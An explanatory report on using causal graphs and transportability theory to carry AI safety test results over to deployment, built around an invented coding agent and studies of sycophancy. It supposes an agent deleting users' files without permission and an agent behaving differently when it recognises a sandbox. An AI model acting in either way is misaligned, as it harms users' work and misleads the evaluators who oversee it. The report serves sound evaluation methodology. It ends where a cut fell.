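# Using causal graphs to carry AI safety test results over to deployment

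## Why does a test result not simply carry over to deployment?

Transportability is a part of causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about cause and effect from data. It covers when a result measured in one setting still holds in another, and how to correct the result when it does not. AI developers face this problem each time they release a model, because they measure its behaviour in a setting that evaluators built and then have to judge how it will behave among users.

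A safety evaluation is a set of cases and a rule for scoring what the model does in them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the usual routine. Evaluators assemble adversarial prompts (prompts meant to draw out harmful answers), score the responses, compare the scores with earlier versions or fixed thresholds, and publish the results in safety reports and system cards, the documents that developers issue alongside a model. This gives a rate over the chosen cases, such as three harmful answers in five hundred prompts, but deciding whether to release the model requires knowing the rate in actual use.

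A coding agent makes the gap concrete. The agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands for a user, and its developer wants to know how often it will delete files without permission. Evaluators put it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer system, and give it a batch of tasks. They make many of the tasks infeasible, because they suspect that an agent with no honest way to finish is more likely to do something drastic. They also give it write access every time, since without write access it cannot delete anything. Real users mostly ask for things that can be done, and some of them never grant write access. The sandbox rate may then lie far above the rate in use. It may also lie below it, if real projects contain situations that the evaluators did not think of. (The example is invented, and simpler than any real agent.)

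According to Kaur, who works at a vendor's research lab, a harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way cases are sampled. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Kaur says that an inference from test to deployment requires enough cases to separate signal from noise, test inputs that represent the inputs in deployment, and some reason to think that passing reflects a general property of the model rather than a learned ability to pass the test.

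A bigger test solves only the problem of having too few cases. If a model's true harm rate is one in a hundred, requiring it to cause no harm on 299 test prompts keeps the chance of wrongly certifying it below five percent. But testing the coding agent on ten thousand infeasible tasks would give its developer a very precise deletion rate for infeasible tasks only.

Even a hard test may not show the worst case, because a model's behaviour can depend on some feature of the input that is rare in the test and common in deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) notes that black-box evaluation, in which evaluators query a model and look only at its outputs, implicitly assumes that performance on the evaluation data sets an upper bound on the risk in deployment. One of the paper's illustrations of how this bound can fail is a self-driving car in snow. Suppose snow appears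 in one of every thousand scenarios from which the evaluators draw. A test of five hundred scenarios then has about a sixty percent chance of containing no snow, in which case the result is the same however the car drives in snow.

### External validity

Social scientists worked on this problem long before anyone tested language models. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) distinguished internal validity from external validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment. External validity concerns which populations, settings, treatment variables and measurement variables the effect generalises to.

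Campbell and Stanley wrote that generalising always involves "extrapolation into a realm not represented in one's sample", and that researchers extrapolate by assuming they know the relevant laws. Strictly, the result of an experiment on pupils holds only for pupils of the same age, in the same region, at the same moment in history and with the same orientation in the magnetic field. Researchers ignore the magnetic field when they study pupils, but they would have to consider it if they were studying iron bars. Weighing an iron bar before an experiment has no known effect on it, whereas testing pupils beforehand has often changed how they respond to what follows. Researchers therefore need knowledge of the subject to judge which differences they can ignore, and Campbell and Stanley were content to call these judgements guesses.

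*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) quotes a narrower definition from the economist Charles Manski, under which an experiment has external validity if the distribution of outcomes in the treatment group is the same as it would be in an actual programme. Most safety tests would fail this definition because evaluators deliberately pick out the bad cases. The tests can still be useful, because a result that is wrong for deployment can be corrected if someone knows what differs between the settings and how the difference affects the behaviour.

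Writers on AI evaluation have adopted the older vocabulary of validity. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points to concerns about the external validity of general benchmarks such as MMLU and leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) takes external validity to mean that the evidence extends to the people, circumstances, time periods and workflows involved when an institution uses the system. It notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary Playbook already distinguishes external validity from internal validity and construct validity (whether a test measures what it claims to measure).

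Pearl and Bareinboim complained that the literature on external validity consisted mostly of "threats", accounts of what may go wrong, and rarely of "licensing assumptions", formal conditions under which a transfer is legitimate. They attributed this partly to researchers' incentives. Citing a threat looks prudent, while an explicit assumption attracts criticism, so people "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". For the coding agent, one threat is that sandbox conditions may differ from real use. A licensing assumption would be that, given the same kind of task and the same permissions, the agent deletes files equally often in the sandbox and in real use. This assumption may well be false, but it is specific enough for someone to dispute.

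### Causal models and the do-operator

Stating such assumptions exactly takes a formal language, and transportability uses the structural causal model. In the definition that Pearl and Bareinboim give, a model has four parts: background variables that lie outside it, observed variables, a function for each observed variable that fixes its value from some of the other variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. A model of the coding agent could look like this:

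- m = f_M(u_M): which AI model handles the session
- z = f_Z(u_Z): whether the task is infeasible
- t = f_T(u_T): whether the agent has write access
- y = f_Y(m, z, t, u_Y): whether the agent deletes files without permission

Each function represents a mechanism. The u terms are the background variables, and u_Y covers everything else that affects deletion, including the randomness in how a language model samples its next word. Leaving z out of the equation for t means assuming that users grant write access without regard to whether the task can be done.

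A causal graph is the same model with the details removed. It has an arrow from each observed input to the variable it helps determine, here from M, Z and T to Y, and it has no loops. A two-headed arrow joins two variables whose background causes are connected. Many different sets of functions fit the same graph, which is very useful for language models because nobody can write down f_Y. The analyst has to defend only the arrows, the missing arrows and the independence of the background causes.

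The theory depends on keeping two kinds of probability apart.

*Conditioning*, P(y|x), gives the rate of y among cases where X happened to equal x. An example is the deletion rate in logged sessions where the agent had write access.

*Intervention*, P(y|do(x)), is what the rate of y would be if someone set X to x in every case. An example is the deletion rate if the operator switched write access on for everybody.

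Formally, do(x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. In the model above, the two probabilities agree for write access because nothing influences both T and Y. Suppose instead that users tend to withhold write access when a task looks hopeless. Then z enters the equation for t, and the logged sessions with write access contain a smaller share of infeasible tasks than all sessions do. If infeasible tasks are the ones that lead to deletions, the logged deletion rate understates the rate that would occur if everybody had write access.

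### Two domains and a target quantity

*Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) describes a transfer problem as a pair of domains, a source where researchers have run experiments and a target where they can only observe. Probabilities are written P in the source and P* in the target. For AI evaluation, the source is the *test setting*, where evaluators measure a model's behaviour, and the target is the *deployment setting*, where people use the released model.

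*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) describes the standard case, in which the two domains share their variables and graph and differ only in a known subset of mechanisms. According to *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025), a mechanism differs if its function or the distribution of its background variables changes between domains. For the coding agent, the mechanism for Z differs because evaluators decide what share of the tasks is infeasible, whereas users bring whatever tasks they have. The mechanism for T also differs, because evaluators always grant write access and users only sometimes do. The mechanism for Y stays the same by assumption, and the whole transfer depends on that assumption. It would be false if the agent recognised the sandbox and behaved differently because of it.

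Pearl and Bareinboim observe that no conclusion can carry over from one domain to another if every mechanism might differ between them. The test rate equals the deployment rate when all the mechanisms are the same. In most practical cases, only some mechanisms may differ, and whether a result carries over depends on where those differences enter the causal graph. Analysts mark these places on the graph, which is then called a selection diagram, and check it with a rule called d-separation.

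The quantity that a release decision calls for is

P*(y|do(m)),

the rate of behaviour y in deployment when the developer releases model m. The star places it among real users. The do-operator is there because a release is an action. Before the release no logs of model m in deployment exist, so P*(y|m) has no data behind it. After a partial release logs do exist, but they describe the people who chose to switch early, and those people may bring unusual tasks. Pearl and Bareinboim devised the notation with medical treatments and the like in mind, and to treat the release of an AI model as the treatment is to extend their use of it.

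Evaluators intervene by choosing which model to run, but they do so under their own mix of tasks and permissions, so they have P(y|do(m)) rather than P*(y|do(m)). The two are equal if every difference between the settings is irrelevant to y, or if the differences happen to cancel, which nobody should count on. When they are unequal, the developer can usually still learn about P*(z) before releasing the new model by observing what users ask of the one already on the market. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses such data by having the candidate model write the next response in de-identified conversations with an earlier model.

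### Where the theory came from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to a 1921 paper by the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright. Transportability is much newer. The 2011 paper by the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim opens with a clinical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York City, where the population is older. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, one can estimate its average effect in New York by weighting the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

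In their next example, the trial recorded language skills, which go along with age, but not age itself. The distribution of skills again differs between the two cities. New Yorkers may simply acquire these skills earlier in life and be the same ages, in which case the Los Angeles result holds in New York without correction. But if the difference in skills reflects a difference in age, the uncorrected result may be badly off. The recorded data can look identical in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim concluded that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one, because it requires knowledge of how a difference came about. Their 2014 paper stated the theory more fully for statisticians.

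The 2011 paper used medical examples, but it also mentioned a robot that learns in a simulator and has to act in a new environment. It noted that machine-learning researchers worried a good deal about differences between training and test data but had rarely used causal knowledge to guide their work. *Switching Contexts* (2021) later applied transportability to language processing, in a sense that allows no retraining in the new population. That sense fits a release decision fairly well, since the developer wants to know about the model as it stands.

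Jalaldoust and colleagues apply the theory to prediction models under dataset shift, where the data in use follow a different distribution from the data in development. In one example they constructed, a classifier has an error of 1 percent in one source domain and 4 percent in another, but 49 percent in the target domain, about as bad as tossing a coin. It combines several features, which together almost determine the answer in both source domains, but one of them is pure noise in the target. A second classifier has source errors of 3 and 5 percent and a target error of 4 percent, because the mechanism behind the feature it uses is the same in every domain. The first classifier has the lower average source error, so selecting on that basis would favor the one that fails in the target.

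The same paper presents such guarantees as critical for AI safety, and other papers make the connection more directly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) assumes that a structural causal model can represent an AI system's picture of the world, and derives bounds on what an observer can infer about the system's choices in environments where it has not been observed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) considers steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. The paper uses transportability to frame the question of whether a vector that makes a model honest on one set of prompts will also do so on other prompts, in other models or in deployment. It adds that interpretability researchers have largely not taken up the tools for such problems. Direct applications to safety tests are also scarce.

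## How does a causal graph show which variables to condition on?

To condition on variables, the developer of the coding agent groups sessions by the values of those variables and looks at each group's results separately. If these are the right variables, each group's deletion rate is the same in the sandbox as in real use, and only the group sizes differ. The developer can then calculate the deployment rate by averaging the sandbox rates, weighted by the group sizes in real use.

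If the developer leaves out a variable that matters, part of the difference between the settings goes uncorrected. But conditioning on some variables makes the settings look different even when the agent behaves the same way in both. Analysts work out which variables to condition on and which to leave out by applying a rule called d-separation to the causal graph.

### Chains, forks and colliders

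A path is any sequence of connected arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable in the middle of a path can be part of a chain, a fork or a collider. The lecture slides *Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Horta Ribeiro, 2026) explain all three using a car alarm as an example.

In a chain, the arrows all run in one direction, as in break-in → alarm → police. Break-ins and police visits tend to occur together because a break-in sets off the alarm and the alarm brings the police. But among nights when the alarm went off, knowing whether the police came doesn't help predict whether there was a break-in. The path from break-in to police is open until we condition on the alarm, which blocks it.

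In a fork, one variable has arrows pointing to both of its neighbours, as in break-in ← parking place → alarm. If some streets have both more thieves and more false alarms, break-ins and alarms will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Conditioning on the parking place blocks this path too.

A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, like the alarm in break-in → alarm ← thunderstorm. Break-ins don't depend on the weather in this example, and the path between them is blocked unless we condition on the alarm. If we know the alarm has gone off, hearing thunder makes a break-in less likely, because the storm could have set off the alarm.

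Colliders are the hardest of these to get used to, and Pearl and Bareinboim give an example with two coins. Someone tosses both and reports that at least one came up tails. Each coin now has a two in three chance of being tails. If the first is heads, the second must be tails, but if the first is tails, the second has a one in two chance of being tails. The coins don't influence each other, but among the tosses that fit the report, the result of one carries information about the other. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give an example with students in *Causality and Semantic Separation*. Procrastination and test anxiety may be unrelated among students in general, but both lower exam grades, so they can appear related if a researcher looks only at students with low grades.

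Horta Ribeiro warns against controlling for everything. Infants of smokers had a higher risk of dying than infants of non-smokers, but among infants with low birth weight, those of smokers had the lower risk. Low birth weight has other causes, some more dangerous than smoking. Underweight infants of non-smokers are more likely to have been affected by one of these, so conditioning on birth weight can make smoking look protective.

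The slides also apply the graphs to language models. Suppose a researcher wants to know from ordinary usage logs whether adding "let's think step by step" to a question helps a model answer it. People may add the phrase more often to hard questions, which makes a fork: phrase ← difficulty → correct answer. The phrase could then look useless in the logs even if it helps. The researcher can condition on difficulty, or run an experiment that assigns the phrase at random, which removes the arrow from difficulty to the phrase.

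### The rule for whole paths

Most paths are longer than three variables. In Pearl and Bareinboim's definition, a set of variables blocks a path if at least one of two things is true:

- the path contains a variable in the set that sends out an arrow along the path, as the middle of a chain or a fork does;
- the path contains a collider that is not in the set and has no descendant in the set.

A collider's descendants are the variables reachable from it by following arrows forward, and they carry information about the collider. In Horta Ribeiro's example, his wife often messages him when the alarm goes off. Conditioning on the message therefore has much the same effect as conditioning on the alarm, making break-ins and thunderstorms dependent.

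Blocking a path at any one point blocks the whole path. A set of variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them.

DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears*, adapted from a book by Pearl, has an example that uses the whole rule. Its main path is

x → r → s → t ← u → v → y,

and t also has an arrow to a variable p. With no conditioning, t is a collider and blocks the path, so x and y are independent. Conditioning on p opens the path at t, because p is a descendant of t, and x and y may now be dependent. Conditioning on r as well separates them again, since r is the middle of a chain. But s and y remain connected, because r does not lie between them.

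If a set d-separates two variables, they are independent given that set in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If it does not, Zhang and colleagues explain, they are dependent given the set in at least one such distribution, but in others the influences along different paths may cancel, leaving the variables independent. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025), which looks for suitable conditioning sets without a known graph, calls a graph and a distribution "faithful" when every independence in the distribution corresponds to a d-separation in the graph. An analyst who already has the graph does not need faithfulness to justify a transfer, because d-separation guarantees the required independence if the graph is correct.

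The same rule applies to hidden common causes. A two-headed arrow between two variables stands for a fork whose middle variable is unmeasured. We can't condition on that variable, so a path through the fork stays open unless another variable on the path blocks it.

### Selection nodes

An ordinary causal graph does not show where two settings differ. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore add selection nodes, drawn as squares, and call the result a selection diagram. Each variable whose mechanism might differ between the settings gets an arrow from a selection node. The analyst has to add a node when in doubt and needs a reason to leave one out.

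*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) describes selection nodes as switches between environments. Setting S to the value s* selects deployment, so a deployment probability is a probability conditional on s*:

P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x), s*).

The setting is now a variable in the graph, so d-separation can show whether it still matters to the outcome once other variables are known.

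Leaving out a selection node means assuming that the mechanism behind a variable is the same in both settings, though the variable's distribution may still differ. In the coding-agent example, the overall deletion rate may be far higher in the sandbox than in real use even though no selection node points at deletion, because the assumption covers only the rate for a given model, kind of task and set of permissions. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) makes this kind of assumption for treatments whose effects spread between connected people. Its diagram has only two selection nodes, one for people's characteristics and one for the network's structure, so it assumes that outcomes arise from their causes in the same way in both networks.

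The test and deployment settings normally share one causal graph. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) points out that the variables must then occur in the same order in time in both populations. The shared graph can still represent some differences in structure. If X affects Y in the test but not in deployment, Pearl and Bareinboim keep the arrow X → Y and add a selection node at Y that can switch the arrow off. They concede that knowing where two populations differ is harder than knowing the causal graph of one.

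### S-admissible sets and the transport formula

A set of variables Z is *S-admissible* if Y is independent of S given Z and X in the selection diagram with all arrows into X removed. These arrows are removed because do(x) overrides whatever normally influences X. The analyst checks for independence using d-separation, by listing the paths from each selection node to Y and seeing whether Z and X together block all of them.

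A selection node that points only at X can never affect whether results transfer, because its arrow is one of those removed. Pearl and Bareinboim explain that the randomisation in an experiment "washes away" differences in who tends to get the treatment. In a model release, evaluators and users may choose a model for quite different reasons without affecting the transfer, but what they do with the model afterwards can still affect it.

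If Z is S-admissible and X has no effect on it, the transport formula follows in a few lines from the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. Each rule applies when a particular d-separation holds in the graph. In the formula, Σ_z means summing over all values of Z.

1. P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x), s*). This is the definition of a deployment probability.

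2. = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z, s*) P(z|do(x), s*). This step is ordinary probability. The overall rate is the average of the rates within each group, weighted by the size of the group.

3. = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P(z|do(x), s*). Because Z is S-admissible, the setting makes no difference to Y once Z is known and X has been set. The first rule of the do-calculus allows s* to be dropped from the first factor, which is now something that evaluators can measure in the test setting.

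4. = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P(z|s*). X has no effect on Z, so setting X leaves the distribution of Z unchanged. The third rule allows do(x) to be dropped from the second factor.

5. = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z). This is the same expression with the star notation restored.

The factor P(y|do(x), z) is the experiment's result for each group z, and the factor P*(z) is each group's share of the target setting. Estimating P*(z) takes only observation, so nobody has to repeat the experiment in the target setting.

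Demographers have reweighted rates like this for about a century and call it standardisation. Pearl and Bareinboim think the harder part is justifying the assumption that the rates within groups are the same in both places. This assumption enters the derivation at line 3, and the selection diagram is the argument for it.

More complicated diagrams may need more steps. In general, a causal effect is transportable if the do-calculus can rewrite it so that S appears only in terms without a do-operator. The terms containing S can then be observed in the target, and the terms containing a do-operator can be measured in the source. Bareinboim and Pearl proved in 2012 that this condition is also necessary, so an effect that cannot be rewritten this way cannot be transported using only the assumptions in the diagram.

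### A cause, a proxy and a mediator

Pearl and Bareinboim return to the Los Angeles trial to compare three situations in which a variable Z has a different distribution in New York. Each situation requires a different formula for carrying the trial's result over to New York.

**Z is a cause of the outcome.** Z is age, and New Yorkers are older. The diagram contains S → Z → Y. Conditioning on age blocks this path, so age is S-admissible, and the formula is the one just derived:

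P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z).

**Z is a proxy for a cause.** Z is now language skill, which depends on age but has no effect on the outcome, and nobody recorded age. If people of the same age have different skills in the two cities while the age distributions are equal, the selection node points at skill. The only route from S to Y is then S → skill ← age → Y, where skill is a collider. The path is blocked as long as nobody conditions on skill. The empty set is S-admissible, and the result carries over as it is:

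P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x)).

Adjusting for language skill here would make a correct prediction wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treatment cures 60 percent of older people and 20 percent of younger people, and that both cities are half old and half young, so the cure rate is 40 percent in each. In Los Angeles, 80 percent of the older people and 20 percent of the younger people have high language skills, so the cure rate in the trial is 52 percent among people with high skills and 28 percent among the rest. In New York, people learn languages earlier, and 80 percent of all residents have high skills. An analyst who reweights the trial by skill will predict a cure rate of about 47 percent in New York, although the true rate is 40 percent.

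The mistake is to assume that people with the same skill respond alike in both cities. In Los Angeles a person with high skills is probably old, but in New York the same skills are much weaker evidence of age. Pearl and Bareinboim write the correct rate for a given level of skill as

P*(y|do(x), z) = Σ_age P(y|do(x), age) P*(age|z),

which changes whenever the relation between age and skill changes.

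For the coding agent, too, an observed difference is not enough reason to adjust the test result. Suppose users write shorter prompts than evaluators do. If users are just terse, and prompt length doesn't affect what the agent does, the developer should not adjust the result. If the prompts are shorter because the tasks are simpler, the developer should adjust for the kind of task.

**Z is a mediator.** Z is now something that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the outcome, such as cholesterol level in a trial of a heart drug. Suppose the drug changes cholesterol differently in the target population. The formula is

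P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z|x).

Because the drug itself alters cholesterol, the weights are now the shares among people who take the drug, rather than the overall shares P*(z). The derivation is the same as before down to line 3, which leaves the weights as P*(z|do(x)). If nothing hidden influences both drug-taking and cholesterol, these equal P*(z|x), which an analyst can observe in the target population.

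The mediator also shows why X belongs in the definition of S-admissibility. Conditioning on cholesterol (Z) blocks S → Z → Y, but it also opens S → Z ← X → Y, where cholesterol is a collider. Also conditioning on X blocks that second path. Pearl and Bareinboim's 2011 definition left X out, and their 2014 paper added it.

Mediators complicate release decisions in a way that the medical examples do not show. Suppose a new model makes the coding agent more persistent, so that its sessions run longer and give it more chances to delete something. Suppose also that users interrupt long sessions and evaluators do not. Session length is then a mediator with a selection node, and the formula requires P*(z|x), the distribution of session lengths in deployment *with the new model*. These data do not exist before the release, and logs of the previous model cannot simply replace them, because that model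 was less persistent. But if Z is something the model does not influence, such as the kind of task a user brings, the logs of an earlier model may be good enough.

Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, lists the three formulas side by side and notes that each one determines what to take from the experiment and what to take from observation. This can save a good deal of measurement. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's longer diagrams, X affects Z only through another variable W, and the mechanism behind Z is the one that differs. The transport formula is

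P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) Σ_w P(w|do(x)) P*(z|w).

Only the relation between W and Z has to be measured again in the target. The other two factors come from the experiment and can be estimated separately, so Y, W and Z don't need to be recorded together.

### A hidden common cause

Even when Z causes the outcome, reweighting can fail. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) discusses a programme that gave schools in two Indian cities, Vadodara and Mumbai, an extra teacher for children who had fallen behind. The effect on mathematics was similar in both cities, but the effect on language was weaker in Mumbai, where families were wealthier on average and children already read better. If family income is the only difference between the cities, and no hidden factor influences both income and achievement, an analyst can predict the effect in Mumbai by reweighting Vadodara's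 results to match Mumbai's incomes.

A single hidden common cause of income and achievement, such as the parents' education, is enough to prevent this. Without conditioning on income, the path S → income → achievement stays open. Conditioning on income blocks that path but opens S → income ← education → achievement, because income is a collider on it. Neither choice separates S from achievement, so no S-admissible set exists among the measured variables. Pearl and Bareinboim note that the diagrams with and without the hidden cause are statistically indistinguishable, yet only the diagram without it allows the effect to be transported.

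### The graph of the coding agent

The selection diagram for the coding agent, like the agent itself, is invented. As before, M stands for the model, Z for an infeasible task, T for write access and Y for deleting files without permission. The diagram has these arrows:

- M → Y
- S → Z → Y
- S → T → Y

Selection nodes point at Z and T, the variables whose mechanisms differ between the settings. Both nodes are labeled S for simplicity. No selection node points at Y. The treatment, M, has no incoming arrows in this diagram, so no arrows need to be removed before checking the paths.

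| Condition on | S → Z → Y | S → T → Y | S-admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | open | open | no |
| Z | blocked | open | no |
| T | open | blocked | no |
| Z and T | blocked | blocked | yes |

Conditioning on Z alone leaves the difference in permissions uncorrected. Even among infeasible tasks, the sandbox rate describes an agent that always has write access, while some users never grant it. With both variables in the set, the transport formula becomes

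P*(y|do(m)) = Σ_z,t P(y|do(m), z, t) P*(z, t).

The developer needs the deletion rate for each combination of task and permission, and the share of each combination in real use. In the diagram as drawn, Z and T are independent within each setting, so each share is the product P*(z)P*(t). If users tend to withhold write access from hopeless tasks, the diagram needs an arrow from Z to T. The same set remains S-admissible, but the developer then has to measure how often each combination occurs.

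A hidden common cause could invalidate this result, as it did in the schools example. Suppose neglected projects, full of stale files and broken dependencies, make tasks infeasible and also make the agent more likely to clear files away. Evaluators create infeasible tasks on purpose in the sandbox, often in tidy projects, while in real use such tasks come mainly from neglected ones. An infeasible task is therefore a weaker sign of neglect in the sandbox than in real use, much as a given level of language skill meant different things in the two cities. Conditioning on Z thus opens the path S → Z ← neglect → Y. If the developer can measure neglect, adding it to the conditioning set blocks the path again. Evaluators must then report separate rates for neglected and tidy projects, and the developer must find out how common each kind is in deployment.

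Measuring more does not always help. Let R be whether the transcript of a session goes to a human reviewer. Deletions make a review more likely, so there is an arrow from Y to R. The review policy also differs between the settings. Evaluators might read every transcript, while the company reads only those about which a user has complained. This adds

S → R ← Y

to the diagram. R is a collider, so the path is blocked as long as the developer leaves R alone, and {Z, T} is still S-admissible. But {Z, T, R} is not, because conditioning on R opens the path. Among reviewed sessions, deletions will be much more common in deployment than in the sandbox even if the agent behaves identically, simply because users complain about deletions. Conditioning on a descendant of R, such as the severity score that a reviewer assigns, opens the path as well.

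A developer may condition on R unintentionally by keeping only the transcripts that went to review. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* treats this as a problem of sample selection, where the outcome is visible only for some cases. Its classic example is a study of women's earnings that can observe wages only for women who chose to work. The graph for this problem also has a node labeled S, but unlike the selection nodes of transportability, which send arrows out, this node has arrows pointing into it because it records which cases entered the data. If the outcome itself directly affects which cases enter the data, the developer cannot recover the true rate from those cases without stronger assumptions.

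This need not prevent the coding agent's test results from carrying over, since the transport formula takes the deletion rates from the test and needs only P*(z, t), the share of sessions with each combination of z and t, from deployment. The developer should estimate those shares from a sample of all sessions, including unreviewed ones, because reviewed sessions overrepresent deletions and therefore the infeasible tasks and write permissions that lead to them.

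## How do test and deployment settings differ, and where does each difference enter the graph?

A language model's output probabilities depend only on its weights (the numbers that training produced) and its input. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so the same complete input gives the same probability distribution of outputs in a sandbox as on a customer's computer. Medical trials are more complicated because they can't record everything that matters about their patients. Two people of the same age and with the same diagnosis may respond differently to a drug because of unrecorded genes or habits.

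The complete input includes the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer or business places before the conversation), the conversation so far, including the user's latest message, the results of any commands the model has run, and anything the surrounding software retrieves from stored memory. Sampling settings and small numerical differences between machines also affect the output, and it is simplest to count them as part of the system.

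If measured behaviour differs between test and deployment, there are only four possible reasons: the inputs differ, the environment responds differently to what the model does, the outcome is graded differently, or the deployed system is not the one tested. This argument is based on how language models work, not on a result from the transportability literature.

The argument also covers agents that take many steps. Let x be the opening input, a_k the model's action at step k, r_k the environment's response to that action, and h_k everything that came before step k. The probability of a whole session is

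P(x) × Π_k P(a_k|h_k) P(r_k|h_k, a_k),

where Π_k means multiplying over all the steps. A grader then scores the session. Moving from test to deployment can change the opening inputs, the environment's responses and the grading. The factor P(a_k|h_k) is the model itself, and it stays the same unless somebody changes the system.

Conditioning on the complete input would therefore always be enough to carry the model's behaviour over, but complete inputs almost never recur. A coding session that contains a thousand lines of somebody's project happens once, so almost no session in deployment would have a matching test session. This is an extreme failure of overlap, the condition that every kind of case met in deployment also occurs in the test. To get enough matches, the developer needs to condition on a shorter list of variables.

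Shortening the list risks leaving out a difference that matters. The coding agent's diagram keeps only task feasibility (Z) and write access (T), and everything else in the input becomes part of u_Y. If one of those other features affects deletion and is more common in deployment, the diagram needs a selection node pointing directly at Y, and no conditioning can block that path. Fixing this requires finding the missing feature and adding it to the diagram as its own variable.

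*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) calls what surrounds a task in a test or in use the "measurement context": the system prompt, the message format, the tools and the cues about who is asking. The table below adds the tasks, the grader and the model version. The selection nodes use Pearl and Bareinboim's notation, but their placement is this report's, since Pearl and Bareinboim did not apply the notation to AI tests.

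| Difference | Where the selection node points | Coding-agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and users | Kind of task | Evaluators supply more infeasible tasks |
| Wording and format | Form of the request | Evaluators write full specifications, users write fragments |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | A business adds "keep the workspace tidy" |
| Tools, permissions, harness | Available actions and the text that reaches the model | A business splits each task among several sub-agents |
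| Length and user reactions | Later messages and responses | Users interrupt or argue |
| Stakes | Whether actions have real consequences | Files in the sandbox are copies |
| Grader | The score | Evaluators inspect the disk, the company waits for complaints |
| Model version | Nowhere, because the treatment itself differs | The company releases a later version than the one tested |

### Tasks, users and wording

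A different mix of tasks is the easiest case because it works like a different mix of ages in a medical trial. Wording is harder to study from ordinary logs because people who ask a question and people who state a conviction are often discussing different topics. The topic is then a common cause of the wording and the answer.

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, got around this with an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what users think instead of engaging with it critically. They started with 40 debatable yes/no questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. A language model rewrote each question as ten non-questions with the same content. Some were plain statements, others began with phrases like "I believe" or "the user is convinced", and half of the ten denied the claim. The researchers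 gave each of the 440 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten times, and two language models graded every answer on a scale from 0 to 15.

Answers to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Sycophancy scores for non-questions were 24 percentage points higher, and they rose with the user's certainty: they were lowest for statements, higher for beliefs and highest for convictions. First-person wording raised them further. UK AISI's summary notes that the 24 points are a difference on the graders' scale, which does not mean that an extra 24 percent of answers were sycophantic. Most scores were low, with a median of 1.

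In the graph, wording has an arrow to sycophancy and its own selection node. Suppose evaluators phrase every test prompt as a question, while 70 percent of users' messages on such subjects are not questions. If the 24-point gap in sycophancy between non-questions and questions is the same in deployment, average sycophancy will be about 17 points higher there than in the test (0.7 × 24), even if the model is unchanged. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite this gap as a case where context affects behaviour without requiring evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

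The developer could correct for wording by measuring how users phrase their messages, but this may not be enough, because Dubois and colleagues also found more sycophancy on hobbies and relationships than on medicine and mental health. If people state convictions mostly about their relationships, the developer needs to know what share of messages has each combination of topic and wording. The researchers also used synthetic prompts and one-turn conversations, and they caution that the effects may differ in real use.

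The format of a test can matter as much as its wording. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. From multiple-choice to open-ended, the share of non-sycophantic answers on the sycophancy items rose from 33.7 to 53.3 percent, and the share of safe answers on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, rose from 94.3 to 99.2 percent. But accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4 to 76.2 percent, so there is no single correction for format.

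Even the ranking of models changed with the question format. GPT-5.2 did best on the multiple-choice sycophancy items, with 57.1 percent against 42.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus led on the open-ended items, with 75.0 percent against 60.0 percent. Some of this may be due to grading, because software read off the chosen letter in the multiple-choice format, while a language model judged the open-ended answers. Gringras therefore treats the gaps as differences between whole testing procedures, not as changes in how safe the models are.

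### System prompts and harnesses

Businesses that build on a model usually write their own system prompts, which the evaluators may never see. Dubois and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate sycophancy under different short system prompts, with lower numbers meaning less sycophancy. The estimate was 1.13 when the system prompt told the model to repeat the user's message and then answer it, 0.51 when it added that the answer should not be sycophantic, and 0.16 when it instead told the model to turn the message into a question before answering. A system prompt can weaken the effect of the user's wording, so a correction for wording that is right under one system prompt may be too large under another.

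A harness adds more instructions, along with tools, permissions and software that decides what text reaches the model. In his main study, Gringras ran six models from early 2026 on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and correct refusal. The models answered each item directly and through three kinds of harness:

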